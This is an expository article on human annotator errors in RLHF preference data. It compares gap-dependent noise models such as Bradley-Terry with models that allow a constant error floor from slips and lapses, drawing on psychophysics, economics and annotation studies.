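# Human annotator error in preference data: miss-clicks, misunderstanding, and errors that do not shrink with the gap

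## How people compare outputs, and what counts as an error

Preference data are records of people's choices between two examples of AI behaviour, such as two answers to a question or two short videos of a simulated robot. Developers use them when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these data to train one model to predict people's choices, then trains a second model to produce whatever the first scores highly.

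Annotators, the people who compare the outputs, sometimes choose the wrong one. In the usual statistical models, these errors happen mainly when the two outputs are close in quality, and almost never when one is plainly better. But an annotator who presses the wrong key or reads an instruction backwards can mislabel a pair however large the difference in quality.

### Two ways of asking

A text comparison looks much like an ordinary chat. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers type requests to Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from there. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

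Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, reprint one pair from the Anthropic data. A user wants to steal a car, learns that this is illegal, and replies that they don't care. One response repeats that theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests a ride app. The other briefly defends obeying the law. Neither response is clearly better, and many real pairs are like this.

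The scales annotators use to compare outputs vary. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert presents a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so allows no ties. Bai and colleagues discarded the strength of each preference before training and kept only which output the annotator preferred.

The other classic set-up compares clips of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players, mostly from the judgements of hired contractors. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. For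 a robot called Hopper, the first priority was moving its centre to the right, and height broke ties.

Contractors could also click "tie" if the clips looked about equally good, or "can't tell" if they could not make sense of the clips. To go faster, they could use the left and right arrow keys to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". The Atari instructions told them to play the game for five minutes first, because a short clip often means little to someone who has never played.

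### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that gives an item a numerical score. In training, the network scores both items of a labelled pair. A statistical rule called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that an annotator would choose the first item. The training procedure compares this prediction with the recorded choice and adjusts the network so that the chosen item scores a little higher and the other a little lower. Over thousands of pairs, the scores come to account for most of the choices.

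Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs marked "can't tell". They also allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random. Wrong labels are not marked in the data, so the network learns from them as it does from the other labels.

Some collection methods turn a single error into several wrong comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all the pairs it contained (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Nine responses make 36 pairs, and if an annotator puts the best response last, eight of those pairs are reversed.

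### The gap

Suppose that each item has a true quality, or reward. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in true quality between the two items in a pair. Pairs range from close calls, where the gap is narrow, to clear-cut ones, where it is wide. Because the gap measures only this difference, two wrong answers can have a wide gap and two excellent ones can have none. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the other without being correct.

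For text, nobody observes Δ directly, and Dsouza and Kovatchev describe response quality as a latent variable. Researchers use proxies instead, such as how strongly the annotator said they preferred the winner, how many other annotators chose it, or how far apart a trained reward model scores the two items. All of these come from the same kind of judgement whose errors are in question. An annotator who misreads the question may well report a strong preference for the worse response, which makes that response look clearly better.

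### Error, taste and indifference

Two annotators can choose differently without either making an error, because they may want different things. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, 87 participants compared answers to their own past queries, written with and without access to their personal details. If one participant likes an answer that mentions her job and another finds such mentions intrusive, no third party can correct either of them. To map differences of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data at scale, split its human-verified labels into objective and potentially controversial ones, and concluded that some preferences are ill-defined however carefully the task is structured.

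Annotators may also have no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no preference in 20% of the labels they gathered, and 148 of the 821 judgements that survived filtering in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were ties. An interface without a tie button makes indifferent annotators choose more or less at random, and the resulting labels look like any others. It would be odd to call these labels errors, since the annotators had no preference to misreport. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by discarding every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference.

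An annotator makes an error only when there is a right answer and they miss it. Researchers who study human error distinguish two ways this can happen.

### Slips and mistakes

The psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended, a definition quoted in *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*. James Reason, another psychologist, distinguished failing to carry out a sound plan from faithfully carrying out a wrong one, and he called the second a mistake. Safety researchers widely adopted this distinction. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the most common definition of error in the medical literature derives from Reason's and covers failures of both execution and planning.

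In a Hopper pair, the left clip might show the robot moving briskly to the right and the right clip might show it falling over. A contractor who means to choose the left clip but hits the right arrow key has made a slip. A contractor who presses right on purpose, thinking that the arrow key should match the direction in which the better robot travels, has made what Reason calls a mistake, or in plainer terms for labels, a misunderstanding. Both errors produce the same wrong label, but the first contractor would correct it at once if shown it, while the second would defend it and go on to mislabel the next pair like it.

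Stricter writers distinguish Norman's slip, which is a fault of cognition, from a tremor or a clumsy movement. The distinction hardly matters for a label, because in either case the annotator judged correctly but recorded the wrong answer. Researchers have also applied the scheme to computer interfaces. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error*, for example, treats unintended clicks as slips.

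Inattention is harder to classify. An annotator whose mind has wandered may press a key without considering either item, so the answer neither misreports a sound judgement nor follows from a wrong plan. The usual term for such an answer is a lapse, though Reason used that word only for failures of memory. When there are two options, a lapse gives the right answer half the time by chance.

### Measured against what?

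Counting errors requires a standard for the correct label. Four standards are in use, and the same label can be correct under one and an error under another.

Games and simulated robots offer the firmest standard for judging errors, because program code computes the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues used this reward to build a synthetic annotator that always preferred the clip with more of it. But such a reward exists mainly where nobody needs human labels, and even there it can differ from what the annotators were told. The original robot tasks penalised large torques, which a viewer cannot see, so the researchers removed that penalty. On a task called Ant, they told people to prioritise standing upright, and learning from those human labels earned clearly more of the task's own reward than learning from the synthetic annotator. A label that follows the upright rule can still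 contradict the reward on a given pair of clips, and whether it is then an error depends on whether the rule or the reward is the standard.

For text, the natural substitute is an expert's judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, compared annotators' choices with the researchers' own. On the pairs with the most researcher labels, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Experts who disagree with each other on about a quarter of the pairs are a poor standard for measuring annotator error. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights or hasty judgments, though people who discuss a case also tend to converge for social reasons.

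Taking the majority of several annotators removes the need for an expert, but it multiplies the cost, and most comparisons in that summarisation project had only one label. The majority can also be narrow. In one of the project's published examples, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary is entirely accurate but misses the point of her post, while the other conveys the general point but gets a detail wrong. Four annotators chose the second and three chose the first, and it would be absurd to score those three as errors. A majority also doesn't protect against a fault that everyone shares. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and noticed that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

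The remaining standard is the annotator's own second judgement. It doesn't count differences in taste between people as errors, because it compares each person only with themselves. It should also catch most slips, since people seldom miss-click twice on the same pair. It cannot catch a misunderstanding that the annotator still holds, and when the two answers differ, it doesn't show which one was wrong. Such differences are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked again after three days chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.

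### Why agreement is not accuracy

There is no settled standard for what counts as an error, so researchers mostly publish agreement rates. The figures from 2020 and 2022 come from work with much weaker models than today's, but people still cite them as a measure of how noisy preference data are. Newer figures fall in a similar range, including one from a check on 300 sampled prompts in *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically.

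| Source | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers | about 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
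| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group of annotators, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | pairs of students, on Anthropic's data | 59% (81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with anything) |
| *TaP* | human annotators with each other | close to 80% |

These rates are not strictly comparable because they come from different pairs, and agreement depends on how difficult the pairs are. In the summarisation project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. The rates also depend on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students made opposite choices on 19% of pairs, and on a further 22% one of the two had no preference. Ouyang and colleagues' second group skipped the screening test that the first group had passed, yet its members agreed with each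 other more. This probably doesn't mean that screening makes people worse judges.

It is tempting all the same to turn an agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each miss it with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

(1 − e)² + e².

An agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate e of about 16%. Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers implies a crowdworker error rate of about 25% if both groups err equally often, or 37% if the researchers never err.

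The larger flaw is the assumption that all disagreement is error. If 84% of people sincerely prefer one item on every pair and 16% prefer the other, two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time, even though nobody has made an error. Agreement is also 73% if annotators settle 54% of the pairs by coin flip because they are toss-ups, and answer the rest perfectly. Shared errors raise agreement, because two annotators who misread an instruction in the same way give the same wrong answers.

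In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random choices on toss-up pairs could not produce that rise, because the majority of three random choices is as random as a single one. Independent errors could. If everyone, including the researchers, erred at the same rate, 72% agreement would imply an error rate of about 17%, which predicts a rise to about 78%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from individuals varying around a shared preference. However, real differences in taste would produce the same rise, and so would errors confined to the closer pairs.

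## Errors that shrink with the gap and errors that do not

If annotators erred only because they judged quality imperfectly, their errors would fall mostly on close pairs. They would often misrank two nearly equal summaries but almost never rank gibberish above a good summary. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a formula in 1927, and most reward models use a closely related one.

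### Noise that a wide gap outweighs

In Thurstone's account, each item leaves the annotator with an impression, which equals its true quality plus a random error from a bell curve. The annotator chooses whichever item left the better impression, and so picks the worse one only if the random errors favour it by more than the gap. If the errors on a single item have standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation √2·s, and

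P(correct) = Φ(Δ / (√2·s)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no gap, the chance of a correct answer is one half. As the gap widens, random errors large enough to outweigh it become rarer, and the chance approaches 1.

The Bradley-Terry model puts the logistic function σ in place of Φ:

P(correct) = σ(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here β is the annotator's precision. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, vary it to simulate annotators of differing ability. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and as β grows, accuracy approaches 100%. The odds of a correct answer are e^(βΔ) to 1, so with β = 1 each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that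 one beats the other.

Most reward-model formulas leave out β, the annotator's precision, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every true reward. Whether a reward gap of 4 is large therefore depends on β.

Thurstone's curve and the logistic curve nearly coincide for close pairs. When the gap is divided by 1.7 in Thurstone's curve to put the two on the same scale, both give an error rate of about 12% at a gap of 2. At a gap of 6, Thurstone's curve gives 0.02% and the logistic gives 0.25%. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic's popularity to a better empirical fit and convenient mathematics. The choice hardly matters here, because both error rates approach zero as the gap grows.

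Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula for annotators who always make the same choice between the same two responses. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The labels are random only because the developer draws annotators at random from a crowd whose biases differ. If the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. In this model, a "wrong" label may reflect only a difference of taste. The same formula also follows if the comparison itself is random, so a good fit to the data cannot show whether annotators differ from each other or are individually inconsistent. In either case, only a bias or random error larger than the gap can reverse a label.

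Sun and colleagues support the claim that people confuse similar items by citing psychological work on absolute identification, a task in which people try to name which of several stimuli, such as tones, they were just presented with. This work is reasonable evidence that similarity causes confusion, but it doesn't show that similarity is the only cause of wrong answers.

### The same curve with a floor

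Suppose that on a share λ of comparisons the annotator answers without regard to the items. On the rest, they are right with probability σ(βΔ), as before. A random answer is right half the time, so

P(correct) = (1 − λ)σ(βΔ) + λ/2.

As the gap grows, σ(βΔ) approaches 1 and the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 − λ/2. The error rate never falls below λ/2, the error floor.

Slips produce the same curve. If an annotator judges with precision β but records the opposite answer on a share ε of comparisons, a correct label can arise from a right judgement faithfully recorded or from a wrong judgement accidentally reversed:

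P(correct) = (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + ε(1 − σ(βΔ)) = (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔ) + ε.

Setting ε = λ/2 gives the lapse formula again, so an annotator who reverses 5% of answers produces the same curve as one who randomises 10% of them.

The table gives the error rates for an annotator with β = 1, without lapses and with a lapse rate of 10%. The last two columns show less precise annotators who never lapse.

| Gap Δ | β = 1, no lapses | β = 1, λ = 0.1 | β = 0.9, no lapses | β = 0.483, no lapses |
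|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 0.45% | 5.2% |

When the gap is 0, a careful answer is no better than a random one, so lapses add nothing to the error rate. They raise it by about two percentage points at a gap of 1 and multiply it by 21 at a gap of 6.

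### Telling the two apart

Lowering β, which treats lapses as imprecision, does not reproduce their effect at every gap. In the last column of the table, a β of 0.483 matches the 5.2% error rate at a gap of 6 but nearly doubles the error rates at gaps of 2 and 4. At a gap of 10 it gives an error rate of only 0.8%, while the annotator who lapses still errs 5% of the time. Under the plain formula, the odds of a correct answer grow without limit as the gap widens for any β above zero, but with λ = 0.1 they never exceed 19 to 1.

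On close pairs, however, the two are nearly impossible to separate. For small gaps the formula with a floor is approximately

P(correct) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − λ)βΔ/4,

so only the product (1 − λ)β affects the answers. An annotator with β = 1 who lapses on 10% of comparisons looks just like one with β = 0.9 who never lapses. At a gap of 0.5 their error rates are 38.98% and 38.94%. It would take about five million comparisons at that gap before the difference amounted to twice its standard error. At a gap of 6, by contrast, 200 comparisons would yield about ten errors from the annotator who lapses and one from the other.

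Ordinary preference data may contain few such wide gaps. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and built a deliberately difficult dataset from the two middle-ranked responses. The average difference in score was similar to that of randomly chosen pairs. They concluded that random pairs are often too alike, and proposed comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the average gap.

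Under their noise model, wider gaps are an easy way to get better labels. A floor on the error rate limits the benefit. Moving from a gap of 2 to a gap of 6 cuts the error rate from 11.9% to 0.25% for an annotator who never lapses, but only from 15.7% to 5.2% for one with λ = 0.1. The wider pairs would still be worth collecting because they reveal the floor.

### The lapse parameter in psychophysics

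Psychologists who study perception met this problem long before reward models existed. In a typical experiment, an observer sees two patterns and reports which has the higher contrast. The psychometric function gives the probability of a correct answer for each size of difference. May and Solomon (2013) explain in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* that researchers often fit these data with a Weibull function, a flexible curve that approaches perfect performance as the difference grows, as the logistic does.

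Human observers rarely perform perfectly, because their concentration lapses. If the fitted curve must rise to 100%, a single wrong answer on an easy trial can distort the whole fit. Such a curve makes that answer so improbable that the fitting procedure flattens the curve to accommodate it, and the observer seems much less sensitive to small changes in the difference than they are. Many researchers therefore add a lapse parameter, which lets the curve level off below 100%.

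The correction can be large. When May and Solomon refitted one observer's data with a lapse parameter, the parameter was estimated at 0.0645 and the estimated steepness of the curve rose from 1.21 to 6.70. That case was extreme, and for half of the 14 data sets they fitted this way, the lapse parameter was practically zero. But an estimate near zero is weak evidence that the observer was attentive, because many of the data sets had no measurements where the curve flattens out and so barely constrained the parameter. Experiments designed to measure lapses need trials easy enough to make an honest error unlikely.

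Lapses are not the only possible cause of an error floor. In May and Solomon's account, the observer first converts each stimulus into an internal signal, and noise then enters the comparison of the two signals. If the internal signal stops growing beyond some level, two very different stimuli can produce nearly the same signal, and errors will persist however wide the physical difference becomes. Something similar could happen with text. An annotator who cannot follow either of two long proofs may find them equally impressive, though one is correct and the other worthless, and so choose almost at random even while paying attention. We therefore can't tell what causes a floor from the error rate on wide gaps alone.

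### The tremble in economics

Economists who study choices between gambles have had the same argument about error. People often choose differently when they face the same pair of gambles twice, so testing a theory of what people prefer also requires a theory of error.

Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that each person has a true preference in every pair of gambles and a constant chance of choosing against it. Economists call this error a tremble, after the trembling hand of game theory. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, instead added normally distributed noise to the difference in value between the two gambles. This is Thurstone's idea in another setting, and economists name it after Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics.

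Both pairs of researchers modelled noise mainly to compare theories of preference. Harless and Camerer analysed 23 data sets and found that the best theory depended on how much simplicity one would give up for a better fit. Hey and Orme had 80 people answer 100 questions on two occasions. They concluded that expected utility, the standard theory, describes behaviour reasonably well once one adds noise, and suggested that economists should think harder about the noise.

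Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) did so in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, using data from 92 people who each made 90 choices. Besides trembles and Fechner noise, they tested a "random preference" model, in which a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next but each choice follows from their tastes at that moment. The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble. The tremble can explain why someone would choose a gamble that is worse on every count, which varying tastes alone cannot, since no sensible tastes favour such a gamble.

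Trembles also became less frequent as people gained experience. If the same holds for annotators, λ describes a person at a particular stage of the work, and a floor measured in the first hour could overstate the floor in the tenth. Gambles with stated prizes and probabilities are much simpler than chatbot answers, so we can infer little about preference data from the size of the trembles the economists measured. Their comparison is relevant because it tested a constant error against a gap-dependent one on the same choices, and a model with a constant component did better.

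### The 10% allowance

The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for puts a floor into their reward model. The predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first clip becomes

0.9·σ(Δ̂) + 0.05,

where Δ̂ is the difference between the two clips' predicted rewards, each summed over the length of the clip. The reason they gave is that people have a constant probability of error, which "doesn't decay to 0" as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

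They list this among several changes they found helpful in early experiments. They do not present the 10% as an estimate from the contractors' answers, so it is not evidence of how often the contractors lapsed. The reasoning is still plausible, given how quickly the contractors answered.

The figure itself invites a mistake by a factor of two. If 10% of answers are random, half of those are right by chance and the floor is 5%. If annotators reverse 10% of their answers, the floor is 10%. Psychophysicists add to the confusion, because many of them write the curve as

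P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(Δ),

where γ is the chance level, one half for two options, and F rises from 0 to 1. In that notation accuracy levels off at 1 − λ, so λ is the floor itself. A published "lapse rate of 5%" can therefore mean that observers get 5% of easy trials wrong, or 2.5%.

Lapse rates and flip rates also have different limits. An annotator who answers everything at random has a lapse rate of 100% and a flip rate of 50%. A misread instruction can push the flip rate above 50%, but inattention cannot, because it doesn't make someone wrong more often than chance. A flip rate above 50% therefore has no equivalent lapse rate.

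### Which noise is realistic?

To test how a training method handles wrong labels, researchers usually take clean labels and corrupt them, so they must choose an error curve. Many reverse a fixed share of labels at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists four papers from 2024 alone that assume a fixed rate. Others make reversals more likely on close pairs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, offers both kinds of error.

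Sun and colleagues reverse labels with probability 1 − σ(βΔ), which they consider more realistic than injecting noise at random. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowers the overall error rate from 38% to 5%, a range they regard as matching human annotation. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, also call gap-dependent errors "a more realistic noise model" than uniform ones, because annotators disagree more often about ambiguous cases.

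This criticism is sound when applied to a fixed flip rate on its own. If a researcher reverses 10% of perfect labels, the simulated annotator is right 90% of the time on both obvious pairs and near-ties, and nobody judges near-ties that well. But replacing the constant accuracy with σ(βΔ) makes the simulated annotator almost never wrong on obvious pairs, which is also hard to believe of anyone who works through thousands of comparisons. A model can include both kinds of error, as the formula with a floor does. Sun and colleagues' theory permits this, since it assumes only that accuracy rises with the gap and lies between one half and 1. A curve that levels off at 95% meets that condition, but their experiments use a curve without an error floor.

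Matching the overall error rate of human annotators does not ensure a match at each gap either. If the five gaps in the table were equally common, an annotator with β = 1 and λ = 0.1 would have an overall error rate of 21.4%, and so would an annotator with β = 0.74 who never lapsed. On the widest pairs, however, the first would err 5.2% of the time and the second 1.2%.

The choice of error curve can change whether a method appears robust. Chittepu and colleagues train language models on labels that record which of two preferences an annotator judges stronger, so the relevant gap is the difference between two preference strengths. When they reversed these labels at a uniform rate, the models' win rates fell as the noise increased. When reversals depended on the gap, win rates held steady or rose slightly, and accuracy on test pairs rose from 80.6% to 84.3% for one version of the method and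 from 67.2% to 69.5% for another. They concluded that the method is robust to annotator noise.

That conclusion deserves some caution. Their noise setting is a temperature, equivalent to 1/β, which they raised from 1 to 16. At a temperature of 16, a gap of 4 gives a correct label only 56% of the time, compared with 98% at a temperature of 1. Unless the gaps in their data run well above 4, the noisiest labels were close to coin flips. The method gained from these labels, but more noise harmed it in the uniform test, whose highest setting was exactly a coin flip. Because these results conflict, the two tests probably reveal little about real annotators.

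Xu and colleagues object to a fixed rate for a different reason, calling it "ungrounded" to assume that errors are independent of the content. In their model, an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry rule, and then outside factors may reverse the label. The probability of reversal depends on the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the estimated gap. If none of these features matters, the model reduces to a constant flip rate. If the probability of reversal falls to zero as the gap grows, the error rate has no floor. The model therefore lets researchers estimate from data whether a floor exists.

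The evidence for this attractive framing is thin so far. In their tests with added noise, a randomly initialised model determines which labels to reverse, so the results show how well their method handles these artificial errors but leave open whether people make them. Their proof that training recovers the reversal probabilities also assumes that the preference model already predicts the clean preferences correctly. One of their own examples, distraction in the annotator's surroundings, fits a constant error rate fairly well, because interruptions such as a ringing phone are unrelated to the content of the responses. Longer responses do, however, leave more time for interruptions.

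Misunderstandings are a stronger argument for content-dependent error. An annotator who misreads one criterion will mislabel the pairs that depend on it and judge the others normally. Any error curve that pools everyone's answers can also hide who is making the errors. Suppose one annotator in ten believes the arrow keys work in reverse, and all ten have β = 1. At a gap of 6, the pooled error rate is about 10%, the same as if everyone slipped on a tenth of their answers. But nine of the annotators are almost always right, and the tenth is wrong 99.75% of the time. That person's errors become more likely as the gap widens, because they see more clearly which clip is better and so press the wrong key more reliably.

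## Miss-clicks and lapses of attention

To record a preference, an annotator reads two items, judges which is better, works out which button or point on a scale stands for that judgement, clicks it and submits. A wide gap between the items makes judging easy but barely helps with the other steps.

### Reading and judging

Some annotators barely read the items. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 crowdworkers compared responses from the Anthropic data, with the text blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs. In 1.9% of trials, the worker uncovered fewer than 10% of the words. Since the interface didn't let workers go back, the researchers suspect that some of them clicked through by accident. Others may have had a good reason to stop early, such as one response being far too long. If the workers guessed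 in all of these trials, they would add about one percentage point to the error floor.

Direct data on miss-clicks, corrections and speeding in preference work are scarce, and this 1.9% is about the closest available figure. It could be too low for ordinary annotation, because people can move a mouse over words without taking them in, and because each worker judged only ten pairs. Annotators who judge thousands of pairs are probably less careful.

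Partial reading is much more common. Workers tended to skip words near the ends of responses, and skipped more in the response they rejected (about 22 words) than in the one they chose (about 16). This usually seems harmless, since annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed. But when annotators read only part of a response, the position of a difference matters more than its size. If one response gives sound medical advice and then recommends a fatal dose in its last line, an annotator who stops halfway will miss the error, even though it makes that response far worse.

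*Sit still and pay attention* (Jones, 2018), a study of concentration during perception tests, suggests that lapses are one extreme of a continuum of attention. A half-attentive person might still get easy comparisons right while doing worse on hard ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, that lowers β but does not change the error floor, so only some of the errors people attribute to inattention are independent of the gap.

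### From judgement to click

An annotator who knows which response is better can still click the wrong button. Researchers often randomise which response appears on the left, so the better one keeps changing sides, and an annotator can confuse left with right. Annotators can also momentarily forget which way a rating scale runs.

Jones treats an answer as a coin flip when it comes from a lapse, in which the observer briefly forgets what judgement the task requires or how to respond. This fits someone who doesn't know which answer to give, but not someone who misremembers the rule. A worker who switched from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness pairs to their harmlessness pairs could reverse a label by briefly forgetting that the task was now to pick the worse response.

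An annotator who double-clicks may also answer the next pair by accident if it loads between the two clicks. If the responses are randomly assigned to sides, such an answer has the same effect as a lapse. A distracted annotator may also repeat their last answer. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* reports a loosely similar effect in perception. People lapsed more in what it calls the internal mode, and how much more depended on what they had perceived on the previous trial.

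Finally, an annotator may tap or click the wrong option by accident. The difference in quality between two chatbot answers has no obvious effect on how likely this is.

### How the answer format changes the damage

Suppose an annotator thinks response A is much better than response B. They mean to press A if there are two buttons, or 1 on an eight-point scale where 1 to 4 favour A and 5 to 8 favour B. The table shows the answers that would result from three kinds of error.

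| Error | Two buttons | Eight-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the neighbouring option | B | 2, which still favours A |
| Reads the options backwards | B | 8, the strongest preference for B |
| Answers without looking | A or B at random | any point, on B's side half the time |

On the eight-point scale, a slip of one step changes the winner only between 4 and 5, where the annotator hardly preferred either response. A slip that would otherwise be independent of the gap therefore affects mostly close pairs. If the developer also drops the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, a one-step slip cannot reverse any label that remains. An annotator who reads the scale backwards, however, turns a strong preference into an equally strong one for the wrong response, which does extra harm if the developer trains on the strength of preferences.

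The arrow keys that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors provided a similar safeguard, perhaps by luck. On an ordinary keyboard, the down key sits between left and right, so a contractor who missed the left key by one place would record "can't tell", and the researchers dropped those pairs. To reverse a label, the contractor had to miss by two keys or mix up the directions.

The damage from a ranking error depends on how far it moves the responses. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine responses reverses one of its 36 pairs, probably one where the two responses are close in quality. Ranking the responses from worst to best by mistake reverses all 36.

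### Are slips equally likely on every pair?

The flip rate may instead rise with the gap, because clear pairs need less thought and annotators may answer them faster and make more slips. de Langis and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence that annotators answer clear pairs faster. Annotators who agreed with each other spent 315 milliseconds per word on the responses, compared with 338 for those who disagreed. The difference is only 7%, agreement is a loose proxy for the gap, and the researchers did not measure whether faster readers slip more.

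On the other hand, a glaring wrong answer may catch the annotator's eye. Suppose that annotators slip on a share ε of comparisons, and that they notice and correct a slip with probability c(Δ). The flip rate that remains is

ε(1 − c(Δ)).

If c(Δ) approaches 1 as the gap widens, slips leave no floor on the error rate. If it levels off at one half, the floor is half as high as it would otherwise be.

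Annotators can correct a miss-click only if the interface lets them go back and they look at what they recorded. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, 74% of the workers who re-read anything ended on the response they then chose. This last look before clicking may catch a misjudgement, but it comes too early to catch a miss-click.

### Would the annotator notice afterwards?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their click has been recorded wrongly. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which psychologists secretly swapped the photograph of a face someone had just picked, and most people did not notice.

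Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from the Anthropic data. After four of these choices, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they were asked to justify the choice. Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

Some participants defended an answer they had rejected minutes or seconds earlier. One had chosen a careful account of how Lucifer came to be linked with the morning star, was then shown the rejected answer in its place, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications like this, based on the swapped text, made up 21% of the total. In another 34.5%, participants described the response they had actually chosen, as if they had not taken in the one on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague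 to match to either response.

These results suggest that asking annotators to look over their answers would catch few slips. However, the 91% figure measures how often people did not object, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

Real review screens may also work better than Wu's, which showed a single response with no A or B label. If a screen showed both responses with the chosen one highlighted, people could compare them. Someone who actually miss-clicks may also feel their finger slip, a cue that Wu's participants never had.

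The experiment does not estimate how often annotators slip, because Wu created all 200 wrong records. It also does not settle whether c(Δ) rises with the gap. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close. People who barely prefer one response have little reason to notice a swap. Wu argues that close pairs are the most vulnerable, but the direct evidence comes from a separate test on language models acting as judges. If the same holds for people, annotators would correct more of their slips on clear pairs, and the floor would be lower than the raw slip rate.

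### Errors on easy trials

Psychologists measure lapses with catch trials, comparisons so easy that anyone who is paying attention should get them right. In *Psychophysics with children* (2018), Manning, Jones and colleagues asked 70 children aged six to nine and 19 adults which of two patterns of moving dots moved faster. The speeds were fairly close on most trials, but on catch trials one pattern moved more than five times as fast as the other. Everyone did three sessions of about 15 minutes, each with 16 catch trials.

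About half the participants (52%) made no errors on the catch trials, and most of the rest got one or two wrong in a session. Younger children made more errors than older children, and adults made the fewest. The children spoke or pointed and the experimenter pressed the key, so the children's errors cannot have been their own miss-clicks.

Manning and colleagues also fitted a curve with a lapse parameter to each person's answers. The fitted lapse rates correlated with errors on the catch trials at 0.56 to 0.70, depending on the procedure. Some correlation was inevitable, though, because the catch trials were among the data used for the fits.

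A perfect score on catch trials is weak evidence of perfect attention, because someone who lapses on 5% of trials will still answer all 16 catch trials correctly about two times in three. Errors are also ambiguous. Manning and colleagues point out that a child who makes them might have forgotten how to respond or stopped caring.

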